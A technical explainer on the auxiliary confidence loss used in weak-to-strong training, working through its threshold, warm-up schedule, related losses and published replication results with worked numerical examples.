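### The loss in two forms

Burns and colleagues define the loss for tasks with two classes, such as "yes" and "no":

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

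- $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer for example $x$ is "yes".
- $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, the probability of "yes" that the supervisor gave before the student started training.
- $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise.
- $\alpha$ is the weight on the hardened prediction.
- $\mathrm{CE}(p, y)$ is the ordinary cross-entropy for a prediction $p$ and a target $y$.

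The weight $\alpha$ rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold $t$ changes with every batch so that exactly half of the batch lies above it.

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms combine into one:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

In this form, the student trains towards a single target, the weighted average of the supervisor's weak label and the student's own rounded prediction. With a weak label of 0.3, a prediction that rounds to 1 and a weight of 0.5, the target is 0.65. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit, the number that the network converts into a probability, is the prediction minus the target, so the loss pushes a prediction harder the further it is from its target.

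### A threshold that drops no examples

Suppose a batch has four examples, to which the student gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55. Half of them must lie above $t$, so $t$ falls midway between 0.7 and 0.6, at 0.65. The table adds four weak labels and shows the targets for a weight of 0.75:

| Student's probability | Weak label | Hardened prediction, t = 0.65 | Target | Target if t were 0.5 |
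|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Both models favour "yes" for the third example, at 0.6 and 0.8, but its target is 0.2, so the loss pushes the student towards "no", which neither model favoured. This makes sense only if the two classes are equally common. In that case, a student that favours "yes" for everything is wrong about half the time, and the examples with its lowest probabilities are the most likely to be mistakes. The targets depend on the student's predictions only through their order, so they would be the same if all four of its probabilities were 0.2 lower.

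Setting $t$ at the median also prevents the student from making the second term of the loss almost zero by confidently predicting "yes" for every example, as it could with $t$ fixed at 0.5. With the median, half of the hardened predictions are always 0, so a student that did this would have a high loss.

The confidence loss uses $t$ only to set part of each prediction's target, so examples below $t$ get the same weight as the rest. The second term pushes the four predictions in the table with strengths of about 0.08, 0.23, 0.45 and 0.41. The strongest pushes go to the two predictions closest to 0.5, which a confidence cutoff would remove first.

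In a study of weak-to-strong training in open models, EleutherAI's interpretability team tested a "confidence-window" loss that drops examples according to the student's predictions. It skips every example for which $|f(x) - 0.5|$ exceeds a limit and trains on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy. This removes the examples on which the student is already confident, whereas FlexMatch's cutoff keeps them.

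Some descriptions of the confidence loss confuse the two kinds of threshold. Lang and colleagues restate the loss correctly, and so does *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025). But Xu and colleagues describe $t$ as a confidence threshold, so that only sufficiently confident predictions are hardened. Under that rule, the third prediction in the table would stay at 0.6, and its target would be 0.65 instead of 0.2. Comparing $f(x)$ with $t$ would also be an odd test of confidence, because $f(x)$ is the probability of "yes". A student that is almost certain of "no" would give a value near 0 and fail.

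The weights in their appendix are also reversed. As printed, the weight on the weak labels rises from 0, so training would start with the student's predictions alone. This may be only a notation error, but anyone who reimplements the loss from that description would get a different method.

### When a batch is not evenly split

Burns and colleagues use batches of 32. Even when the dataset is perfectly balanced, a random batch of that size contains exactly 16 "yes" examples only 14% of the time, and the count differs from 16 by about 2.2 on average. The loss would therefore round about 7% of predictions to the wrong class even if the student ranked every example perfectly. These errors fall on the examples closest to the threshold and vary from batch to batch, so they act more like noise than a steady bias.

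Smaller batches make this worse, and a batch of one can't be split at all. EleutherAI processed one example at a time to save memory, so they set $t$ to the median of the student's last 32 predictions.

A threshold at the median is biased when the classes are unequal. If only 20% of examples are "yes", it rounds at least 30% of all examples to the wrong class, however good the student is. When one class makes up more than 55% of a dataset, Burns and colleagues avoid this bias by randomly dropping examples of that class until the two are equal. That requires true labels, which a user of weak-to-strong training would not have. For other data, they recommend estimating each class's share from the weak model's predictions.

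The code that Burns and colleagues released averages the weak labels in each batch and sets the threshold so that the same share of the student's predictions rounds to "yes". If the weak labels average 0.3, about 30% of the batch rounds to "yes". The average weak label determines how many examples round to "yes", and the student's ranking determines which ones. The weak labels in the four-example table average 0.5, so the code would also put the threshold at 0.65.

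Averaging the supervisor's probabilities gives a better estimate of the share of "yes" examples than counting its "yes" answers. Suppose 20% of examples are "yes", and an unsure but calibrated supervisor gives half of all examples a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.3. The average is correctly 0.2, but a count would find no "yes" answers. The average is wrong if the supervisor is biased towards one class. If its probabilities averaged 0.35, the student would have to treat at least 15% of all examples as "yes" when they are not.

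The code's rule can also follow chance differences between batches if the supervisor is good. For example, a batch might have 20 "yes" examples out of 32. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95, its labels average about 0.60, and the code rounds 19 predictions to "yes". If the supervisor is right 65% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.65, its labels average about 0.51, and the code rounds only 16 predictions to "yes". With a weak enough supervisor, the rule is almost the same as splitting the batch in half.

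### When the student outvotes its supervisor

Suppose the weak label $w$ is below 0.5, so the supervisor favours "no", but the student's prediction rounds to 1. The target is above 0.5 if

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha > 0.5, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \alpha > \frac{0.5-w}{1-w}$$

The same calculation applies in reverse when the supervisor favours "yes" and the student's prediction rounds to 0. The table gives the weight needed for several weak labels. The last column shows when a large student reaches that weight in the earlier example of 10,000 labels and 625 steps. The weight in that example rises to 0.75 over the first 125 steps.

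| Weak label | Weight needed | Target at weight 0.5 | Target at weight 0.75 | Step at which the weight is high enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 28 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 48 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 63 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 83 |

The supervisor's confidence affects when the student can override a label, even though no cutoff depends on it. The student can override a low-confidence label early in the warm-up, but overriding a high-confidence one takes about three times as long. An overconfident supervisor's mistakes therefore take longer to correct.

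Burns and colleagues use two maximum weights for the student's own predictions, 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.5, the target favors the student's prediction even when the weak label disagrees, unless that label is exactly 0 or 1. If the weak label is confident, though, the margin is small, and a target of 0.51 trains the student to be undecided. At 0.75, the target always gives the student's predicted class a probability of at least 0.75. Smaller students, whose disagreements with the supervisor are less likely to be right, get the 0.5 maximum, which weakens confident labels without firmly reversing them.

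### Two answers that can sustain themselves

When the weight is high enough, the same example can have two stable outcomes. With a weak label of 0.1 and a weight of 0.75, the target is 0.775 if the student's prediction is above $t$ and 0.025 if below. As long as $t$ stays between those two values, a student that reaches either target will round to the same side next time and get the same target again.

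At a weight of 0.3, only "no" is stable if $t$ is near 0.5. A student that rounds to "yes" gets a target of 0.37, which pulls its prediction below $t$, and the target then drops to 0.07. Once the weight passes 0.44, both answers are stable, so the loss reinforces whichever answer the student rounds to at that point.

The student's preference for "yes" at that point must come from pretraining, since it has trained only towards a label of 0.1. A large pretrained model already groups similar examples together, so a few steps on mostly correct labels can teach it the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. Ending the warm-up before the student starts to copy those mistakes can preserve its better answers.

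If the weight on the confidence loss rises too soon, the student's ranking means little. Burns and colleagues attach a new output layer to the pretrained model and initialize it with the model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". The student's first predictions may therefore reflect how the model uses those two symbols rather than what it knows about the task. In the released code, the output layer instead starts at zero, so every first prediction is exactly 0.5 and there is no ranking. If the weight rises too late, the student may already be copying the supervisor's mistakes, and the loss will reinforce them.

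The released code handles the warm-up differently from the paper. By default, the weight rises from 0 to 0.05 over the first 10% of training, then jumps to 0.5. Low-confidence and high-confidence labels therefore lose influence over the student at the same time. According to the code's documentation, its settings differ from those in the paper, but the results are similar when the gap between the models is large. Xu and colleagues tried warm-ups lasting 20%, 50% and 100% of training and concluded that this phase needs careful tuning.

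The loss reinforces the student's mistakes in the same way. Suppose the true answer is "no" and the supervisor correctly gives "yes" a probability of only 0.1. If the student's prediction is wrongly above the threshold, its target is still 0.775. This is confirmation bias, and the correct weak label has too little weight to stop it.

Some disagreements are also less stable than the two targets suggest, because $t$ depends on the rest of the batch. If both models favour "yes" and the weak label is 0.9, the target is 0.975. If the student favours "yes" but the weak label is 0.1, the target is only 0.775, so the example will tend to rank lower. Suppose the student favours "yes" on half of a dataset, and such an example ranks lowest in that half. A batch of 32 that includes it has a 50% chance of containing more than 16 "yes" examples, in which case the loss rounds the student's prediction for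 this example to 0. Averaged over the two cases, its target is 0.40, which favours the supervisor's "no".

Burns and colleagues also train each student for only two passes on language tasks, so it sees each example just twice. That hardly gives its prediction on one example time to settle on either answer by itself. If the prediction does become stable, it is because the student keeps seeing similar examples on which its predictions round to the same answer.

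### Which premises hold again

Learning-status cutoffs rely on four premises, two of which fail when the supervisor is frozen. The confidence loss restores one of them, that the model being scored is the model being trained, because $f(x)$ comes from the student. As the student improves, its ranking changes, which changes its targets.

The auxiliary confidence loss also partly restores the renewal of labels. It recomputes the hardened prediction at every step, but the weak label, which makes up a quarter or a half of the target after the warm-up, never changes. Training also has far fewer chances to correct a mistake than in FixMatch, because with two passes each target can be revised only once.

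The loss still relies on the assumption that rising confidence reflects rising accuracy, but in a different form. The threshold depends only on the order of the student's predictions, so overconfidence does no harm if the ranking is right. The loss works only if the student ranks examples better than the supervisor does where they disagree. It contains no true labels, so it provides no way to check this, and the hardened targets will raise the student's confidence either way.

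The assumption that classes are equally common matters more than before, because the assumed share of each class goes directly into the targets. If that share is wrong, the targets will include wrong labels even for a perfect student.

### Entropy minimisation and bootstrapping

Burns and colleagues relate their loss to entropy minimisation, a method for semi-supervised learning that Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004, which rewards a model for making confident predictions. EleutherAI show how close the two are. If the student's unrounded prediction replaces the hardened one in the second term, the term becomes

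$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f(x)\big) = \alpha\,H\big(f(x)\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the student's prediction. This works only if training also adjusts the prediction in its role as the target. If training treated the target as a fixed number, the prediction would always match it exactly and the term would have no effect. The hardened version avoids this problem because rounding creates a gap between the prediction and its target.

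The two losses also push hardest at different values of $p$, the student's probability of "yes". The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the student's logit towards "yes", with $\alpha = 1$ and a threshold of 0.5. For entropy, the push is $p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Student's probability | Push from hardened prediction | Push from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
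| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Entropy minimisation has little effect on predictions near 0.5 and mainly makes the student's existing leanings more confident. Training on the hardened prediction pushes even predictions near 0.5 towards a definite "yes" or "no". Entropy minimisation also has a fixed threshold of 0.5, so it would push all four predictions in the earlier batch towards "yes".

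Burns and colleagues tried an entropy loss and one that rewards predictions for their squared distance from 0.5. Both helped when they trained only a new output layer on a frozen model, but usually did worse than the confidence loss when they finetuned the whole model. They also report poor results when the classes were very unequal or they left out the rebalancing step. That fits the shortcut described above, since a student can satisfy either loss by confidently giving every example the same answer.

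Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to favour confident students. They prove an upper limit on the student's expected error that includes the entropy of its predictions, so lower entropy can tighten the limit. But the limit also has a term that depends on the gap between the logarithms of the student's probabilities and those of an averaged teacher. This term can grow as the student becomes more certain. For example, if the student gives a class a probability of 0.01 and the averaged teacher gives it 0.2, the logarithms differ by about 3. The result therefore supports confidence only while that gap stays small.

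The combined form of the loss also derives from research on noisy labels. In 2014, Reed and colleagues proposed a "bootstrapping" loss, which mixes each given label with the model's current prediction. (In weak-to-strong research, "bootstrapping" instead means training a chain of increasingly large models.) The confidence loss uses the same kind of mixture, but adds the balanced threshold and raises the student's share of the target during training. The source of the noise can also differ, because a weak supervisor makes systematic mistakes that a student can learn. To counter that risk, the confidence loss gives the student's own prediction up to three quarters of the target, relying on pretraining to make those predictions useful.

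### Balancing classes with a separate term

A model can also learn to use all classes equally through a separate loss term. Zhang and colleagues tested one, which they took from Arazo and colleagues, as an alternative explanation for FlexMatch's success:

$$L_b = \sum_{c=1}^{C} q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{\hat p_c}, \qquad q_c = \frac{1}{C}$$

Here $\hat p_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $c$ in a batch. The term is zero when every class has the same average.

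In the four-example batch, the average probability of "yes" is about 0.69, so this term would push all four predictions down a little. The median threshold instead pushes the top two up and the bottom two down. A model can satisfy the balancing term perfectly without telling examples apart, by giving every example a probability of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether FlexMatch works mainly because it trains on similar numbers of examples from each class. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, they found these errors:

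| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | 7.47% |
| FixMatch with balancing term | 7.16% |
| FlexMatch | 4.97% |

The balancing term achieved only about an eighth of FlexMatch's improvement. This gain may be due to chance, because FixMatch's error varied by about 0.3 points between runs. The conditions also favoured the term, since CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size. According to the paper, the term makes sense only if each batch is balanced, which FlexMatch does not require.

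Balance seems to be a minor part of the confidence loss too. Burns and colleagues report that their balancing mechanism had little or no effect for most models and datasets, but made a significant difference in a few. It may mainly keep some students from drifting towards one class.

### More than two classes

With two classes, a single ranking of the examples from "yes" to "no" is enough, and the threshold splits it at the right place. With more classes, each example has a different rank for each class, so no single threshold can split them. A batch may also be too small to show how common each class is. For example, a batch of 32 from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is missing at least 968 of them. Burns and colleagues therefore consider their mechanism practical only for a small number of classes, and the released code stops with an error if there are more than two. Researchers still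 use the confidence loss on tasks with more classes, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes it in a comparison on ImageNet.

The simplest adaptation removes the threshold. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, harden the student's prediction by taking its most probable class. This gives up the class balance, so nothing prevents the student from neglecting some classes. They also propose a version in which the weight differs between examples:

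$$\beta(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big) + \exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f_w(x))\big)}$$

The weight $\beta(x)$ replaces $\alpha$. The top classes of the student and the supervisor are $\hat f$ and $\hat f_w$. The aim is to let the student rely on its own prediction when the student is confident.

The printed formula does not do this. Let $c$ be the student's probability for its own top class and $d$ its probability for the supervisor's top class. The two exponentials are then $1/c$ and $1/d$, and the weight simplifies to

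$$\beta(x) = \frac{d}{c+d}$$

When the models agree, $c$ equals $d$ and the weight is 0.5. When the student assigns 90% probability to one class and 5% to the supervisor's choice, the weight on its own prediction falls to about 0.05, so it trains almost entirely on the supervisor's label. Putting the other exponential in the numerator would give a weight of 0.95, which matches the stated aim. As written, the formula gives the student's prediction the least weight when the student most confidently disagrees with the supervisor, though the code behind the experiments may differ.

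*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) instead uses several weak models and estimates a distribution over the classes from their labels and confidences. Its version of the confidence loss includes the student's predictions in that estimate, treating the student as one more labeller, so no threshold is necessary.

Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that would work with any number of classes and might extend to generated text. To compute the target, they multiplied the two models' probabilities for each class and rescaled the results to add up to 1, so an example's target no longer depends on the rest of the batch. This loss beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did much worse than the confidence loss.

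A possible reason is that the student's confidence slows its movement towards the supervisor's answer but never reverses it. With two classes, the odds of "yes" in the target are the supervisor's odds multiplied by the student's. If the weak label is 0.1, the supervisor's odds are 1 to 9, so the target is always below the student's prediction. A student at 0.9 gets a target of 0.5, and one at 0.99 gets about 0.92.

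## How well student-side thresholds work, and when they fail

The auxiliary confidence loss helps most when the student is far more capable than its supervisor. When the two are closer, the effect is small and sometimes negative, and in one published comparison a student trained with the loss was less accurate than its supervisor. The effect depends heavily on what the student already predicts when the loss starts to use its predictions.

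### When the student is much stronger

Burns and colleagues tested the loss on their 22 two-class language datasets, which cover subjects including ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and science questions. Their models, from the GPT-4 family, spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They tuned their settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so the largest student's results do not come from tuning on that student.

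The loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model supervised the largest. If the supervisor had 60% accuracy and the ceiling were 90%, that would raise the student's accuracy from 67.5% to 84%. On many datasets the student nearly matched one trained on true labels. With smaller students, however, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets, for example when the two models were close in size.

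With the confidence loss, the student also agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's accuracy was higher than its rate of agreement with the supervisor. On a two-class task, this can happen only if the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 examples, and the student gets 68 of those right along with 20 of the other 30. The student is then right 88 times but agrees with the supervisor only 78 times (68 when both are right and 10 when both are wrong).

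Training for too long also did less damage with the confidence loss. For large gaps between the models, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of held-out weak labels raised the PGR by 15 percentage points under ordinary training, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss, so some late copying remains. The loss must also help in ways other than preventing late copying, because its gain at the largest gap was about 55 points, far more than perfect stopping would have added.

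The content of the student's predictions seems to matter, so the loss probably does more than hold the student back. In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues got no significant improvement from dropout, stronger weight decay or LoRA, which restricts how far finetuning can change the weights. A loss designed for randomly mislabelled data did not help either. They did not tune these methods carefully, so the evidence is only suggestive.

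That content was easy to elicit from the largest students. On seven of the tasks, Burns and colleagues put five weakly labeled examples in the student's prompt instead of finetuning the student. For the largest students, this matched or beat ordinary finetuning, although finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better. They warn that the pretraining data probably contained questions similar to those in the datasets. If so, the students' own predictions were unusually reliable, and the loss may help less with knowledge that isn't written down in a model's pretraining data.

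The loss was the best method tested only on the language tasks. A chain of increasingly large models worked best for chess puzzles, and an extra round of finetuning on the text of chatbot answers worked best for predicting which of those answers people prefer.

### How much the threshold contributes

Burns and colleagues found that their balancing threshold made little difference in most settings, so most of this gain must come from the rounded prediction itself. On balanced data, the threshold should matter little. If a student predicts "yes" on about half of the examples, the median of its predictions lies near 0.5, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 would round nearly all of them the same way as the balancing threshold. Guo and colleagues used a version without a threshold for images, and it also did better than training on the supervisor's labels alone in six of seven comparisons, although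 most gains were below half a percentage point.

### A replication with open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. They used 25 datasets and excluded four on which the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model were all almost perfect. The student did better than its supervisor on each of the remaining 21.

The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A paired t-test, which compares the average difference with the variation between datasets, gave a p-value of 0.135. A Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranking of the differences by size, gave 0.079. Neither is below the usual limit of 0.05. If the two loss functions were equally good, the confidence loss would win on 16 or more datasets only about 1.3% of the time, so the weaker results from the other tests imply that the differences on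 the five datasets where it did worse were larger than its typical gain. On this evidence, the confidence loss often helps slightly and occasionally does noticeable harm.

The weak effect fits the earlier results from Burns and colleagues, in which the loss also had little effect in the range where EleutherAI estimate their two models would fall. EleutherAI assume that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size, so Llama 3 8B would have had about 256 times the compute of its supervisor, or less than two and a half orders of magnitude more.

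They also tested their entropy loss and their confidence-window loss, setting the window's limit at the median confidence of the weak labels. If that median is 0.8, the student trains only on examples where its probability of "yes" is between 0.2 and 0.8, so it stops training on an example once it becomes confident about it. This prevents bad labels from changing the student's confident answers, but it also prevents good labels from correcting those answers when they are wrong. Neither loss was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

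A filter based on the student's internal representations did worse. EleutherAI fitted simple classifiers to predict the weak labels from the student's activations before finetuning. They then dropped the 10% of examples where a classifier's prediction differed most from the weak label. Students trained on the remaining examples did worse than those trained on all of them.

EleutherAI suggest that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but say their negative results may not hold for larger models, where the confidence loss seems much more effective. The suggestion does not seem to hold in general. When Lang and colleagues used Qwen-1.8B to supervise Qwen-14B on SciQ, ordinary training gave a PGR of 0.45 and the confidence loss gave 0.59, so there was more to draw out. Those two models are closer in size than Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B,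 so the size gap alone does not determine whether the loss helps.

### A weight that changes with each example

Guo and colleagues tested their adaptive weight mostly in image experiments that also trained on true labels. These include the experiments in which students outperformed ordinary supervised training. In the seven comparisons that used only the supervisor's labels, the adaptive weight beat the fixed one by 0.13 to 0.42 percentage points.

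One of these comparisons used ImageNet. The supervisor was a ResNet-50, an older type of image network, and the student was a vision transformer pretrained without labels:

| Training | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 80.36% | 0 |
| Student, supervisor's labels only | 82.32% | 0.62 |
| Student, fixed weight | 82.38% | 0.64 |
| Student, adaptive weight | 82.51% | 0.68 |
| Student, true labels | 83.53% | 1 |

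Most of the recovery came from ordinary training on the supervisor's labels, and the two confidence methods together added 0.19 points.

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that the share of validation images with a weight of 0.5, the value used when the student and supervisor agree, rose during training. They take this as a sign that the student was coming to agree with the supervisor's correct answers, but the share would also have risen if the student had been copying the supervisor's mistakes.

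The method did poorly on text. In the six tests that Lang and colleagues ran, it beat ordinary cross-entropy only twice.

### Reversing the loss

The student can also depart from doubtful labels without using its own predictions as targets. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* compares ordinary losses with reverse cross-entropy and with a close relative, reverse KL divergence. If $p$ is the student's prediction and $y$ the weak label, then

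$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,y) = \mathrm{RCE}(p, y) - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the student's prediction. Subtracting the entropy removes the constant push towards certainty that reverse cross-entropy has. For a single example, reverse KL is lowest when the student copies the weak label exactly, just as ordinary cross-entropy is.

Ordinary cross-entropy and reverse KL differ when similar examples have conflicting labels and the student gives them all the same answer. Ordinary cross-entropy leads the student to the average of the labels, while reverse KL leads it to the average of their logits, which gives confident labels more influence. If three similar examples have labels of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.25, the student ends up at 0.49 with ordinary cross-entropy and at 0.64 with reverse KL, because the one confident "yes" outweighs the two hesitant "no" labels. This helps if the supervisor's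 confident labels are usually right and hurts if they are not. The paper warns that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases.

Under strong assumptions, the paper proves that the student must improve on its supervisor:

$$\mathrm{KL}(F^\star\,\|\,F_s) \le \mathrm{KL}(F^\star\,\|\,F_w) - \mathrm{KL}(F_s\,\|\,F_w)$$

Here $F^\star$ gives the true labels, $F_w$ is the supervisor and $F_s$ is the student, so the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. The proof requires that only the student's last layer changes, that the possible last layers form a convex set, and that one of them gives the true labels exactly. Pretraining must therefore already have produced features from which a last layer can compute the true labels.

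The experiments used 12 combinations of GPT-2 models and preference datasets, with three runs of each. Reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. In two of the 12, students trained with reverse losses did worse than their supervisors, so the guarantee did not always hold in practice. With Pythia, another family of small models, the reverse losses did better in only seven of 12. The paper attributes this to Pythia models being better supervisors, which leaves less noise for the reverse losses to remove.

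The paper also combined the two ideas. Adding the student's hardened predictions to ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.2 improved results slightly, and switching the weak-label term to reverse cross-entropy improved them further. The weight was low because, with batches of only 16, the student's contribution varied too much between batches.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues compared the confidence loss with four others on two preference datasets. On HH-RLHF, it beat ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs of models, by up to 1.70 points when Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B. On CAI-Harmless, where ordinary cross-entropy already gave accuracies of 93% to 96%, the confidence loss beat it for only one of the six pairs. Reverse cross-entropy showed the same pattern. The best result always came from one of two other losses, either the switching loss or the loss that adds the ordinary and reverse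 terms.

### A student that predicts whether it knows the answer

Lang and colleagues do not take the student's confidence at face value. They train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, and check those predictions against true labels from another task:

1. The student answers questions from ARC, a set of science exam questions with true labels.
2. An extra output learns to predict whether the student's answer is correct. The paper calls this probability P(IK), for "I know".
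3. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer if P(IK) is above 0.8.
4. For all other questions, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

For example, the student's P(IK) was 99.6% when it had to judge whether "cancer" correctly answers a question about what happens when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. Its P(IK) was 12.7% when it had to judge whether "respiratory sacs" correctly answers a question about what the small sacs at the end of the bronchioles are called.

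The table shows the PGR for each method Lang and colleagues tested, with Qwen-14B as the student. The product loss multiplies the two models' probabilities to form the target, and the Jensen–Shannon loss is a compromise between forward and reverse KL.

| Method | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
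| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Product loss | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Adaptive weight | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Reverse KL | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Selection by P(IK) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

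Selection by P(IK) did best in all six tests, but it was also the only method that used the true labels from ARC. Lang and colleagues measured the effect of this extra training in a control experiment with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. They trained the extra output on ARC but still gave the student the weak label for every question. The PGR was 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA. The extra training alone produced about three quarters of the gain over ordinary cross-entropy on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA. Selecting labels also helped, most of all on CosmosQA.

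### Does confirmation bias return?

Using the student's own predictions in the target risks bringing back confirmation bias, because those predictions can get worse during training while a frozen supervisor's labels stay fixed. The BoolQ results in the table look like an example. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, all three losses that use the student's predictions in the target or the target's weight left the student less accurate than GPT-2. The losses that only change how the student fits the weak labels left it slightly more accurate than GPT-2.

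When Qwen-1.8B was the supervisor, with 78.92% accuracy, the same three losses all beat ordinary training. The student was the same pretrained model in both cases, but it had presumably learned more of the task from Qwen's better labels by the time its own predictions began to influence training, whereas GPT-2's labels had taught it little worth reinforcing. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the differences in the GPT-2 case are only a few points.

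A student's results depend on which labels are wrong as well as how many. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues flipped some of the true labels to make several sets, each exactly as accurate as a real weak supervisor's labels. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest examples, or on the examples where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident or most confidently correct. The students' results varied widely between these sets.

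The students also went wrong at different times:

- With a real supervisor's mistakes, students often showed the familiar late decline, which the confidence loss reduced.
- With mistakes on the longest examples, students learned the pattern much faster.
- With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training, because there was no pattern to learn.

The confidence loss depends on the student learning the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. The student seems able to do this with a real supervisor's errors, but it may learn a rule as simple as text length before the warm-up ends.

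Burns and colleagues also found that students filtered out random label errors but still learned systematic ones. They took labels from a supervisor whose mistakes the student could easily imitate, then added random errors. Students trained on these labels were about as accurate as the original supervisor.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying possible without any learning. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked for the student's view. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still produced real gains on several tasks, but on most the student had almost no independent belief for it to reinforce. When a student reads off the supervisor's verdict, its rounded prediction only repeats the weak label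 with more certainty.

For large pretrained students with real supervisors, the evidence is mostly against the objection, since the confidence loss reduced copying instead of increasing it. But this depends on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people say, having learned from so much human text. Human supervisors' mistakes might be as easy for such a model to copy as a verdict written in the prompt.

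### When the student's prior belief is wrong

EleutherAI compare weak-to-strong training to Bayesian reasoning. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rough rules than for the truth, but the student's prior favors the truth. By this account, the confidence loss works by giving the prior more weight, so it would also strengthen a false prior belief.

Suppose the recommended dose of a drug changed after the student's pretraining, and the supervisor learned the new dose from true labels. When the question is whether the old dose is still correct, the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of only 0.2, but the student's prediction rounds to "yes". With a weight of 0.75 on the student's prediction, the target for "yes" is 0.80, so the student trains towards the outdated answer. Similar questions about the drug would all have the same error, and each would make the others harder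 to correct. The student's accuracy on the whole dataset might still rise, which would hide the problem.

The tests with different error patterns do not cover this case, because they vary the supervisor's mistakes and not the student's. The closest evidence comes from a few datasets on which larger models did worse than smaller ones even after training on true labels. Burns and colleagues list these among the cases where the confidence loss helped little or did harm. One possible explanation is that pretraining biases larger models more strongly towards the wrong answers on those datasets.

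A student's high confidence can reflect either knowledge or a firmly held mistake, and telling them apart requires some true labels. EleutherAI concludes that people supervising a superhuman model would need a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human judgments.

### Unequal classes

Almost all of these results come from balanced data. Burns and colleagues balanced both their training and test sets, so their scores do not measure how much harm a median threshold does when one answer is rare.

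The choice of metric can also hide that harm. EleutherAI measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a random "yes" example ranks above a random "no" example. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are fraudulent, and a student trained with a threshold at the median labels all 50 as fraudulent, along with 450 honest ones. Its ROC AUC would still be perfect if it ranked all 50 above every honest message.

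Imbalance may also have contributed to the poor BoolQ results. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes". If Lang and colleagues kept those proportions, the student trained with the confidence loss, at 62.22%, did about as well as one that always answers "yes".

### Open-ended generation

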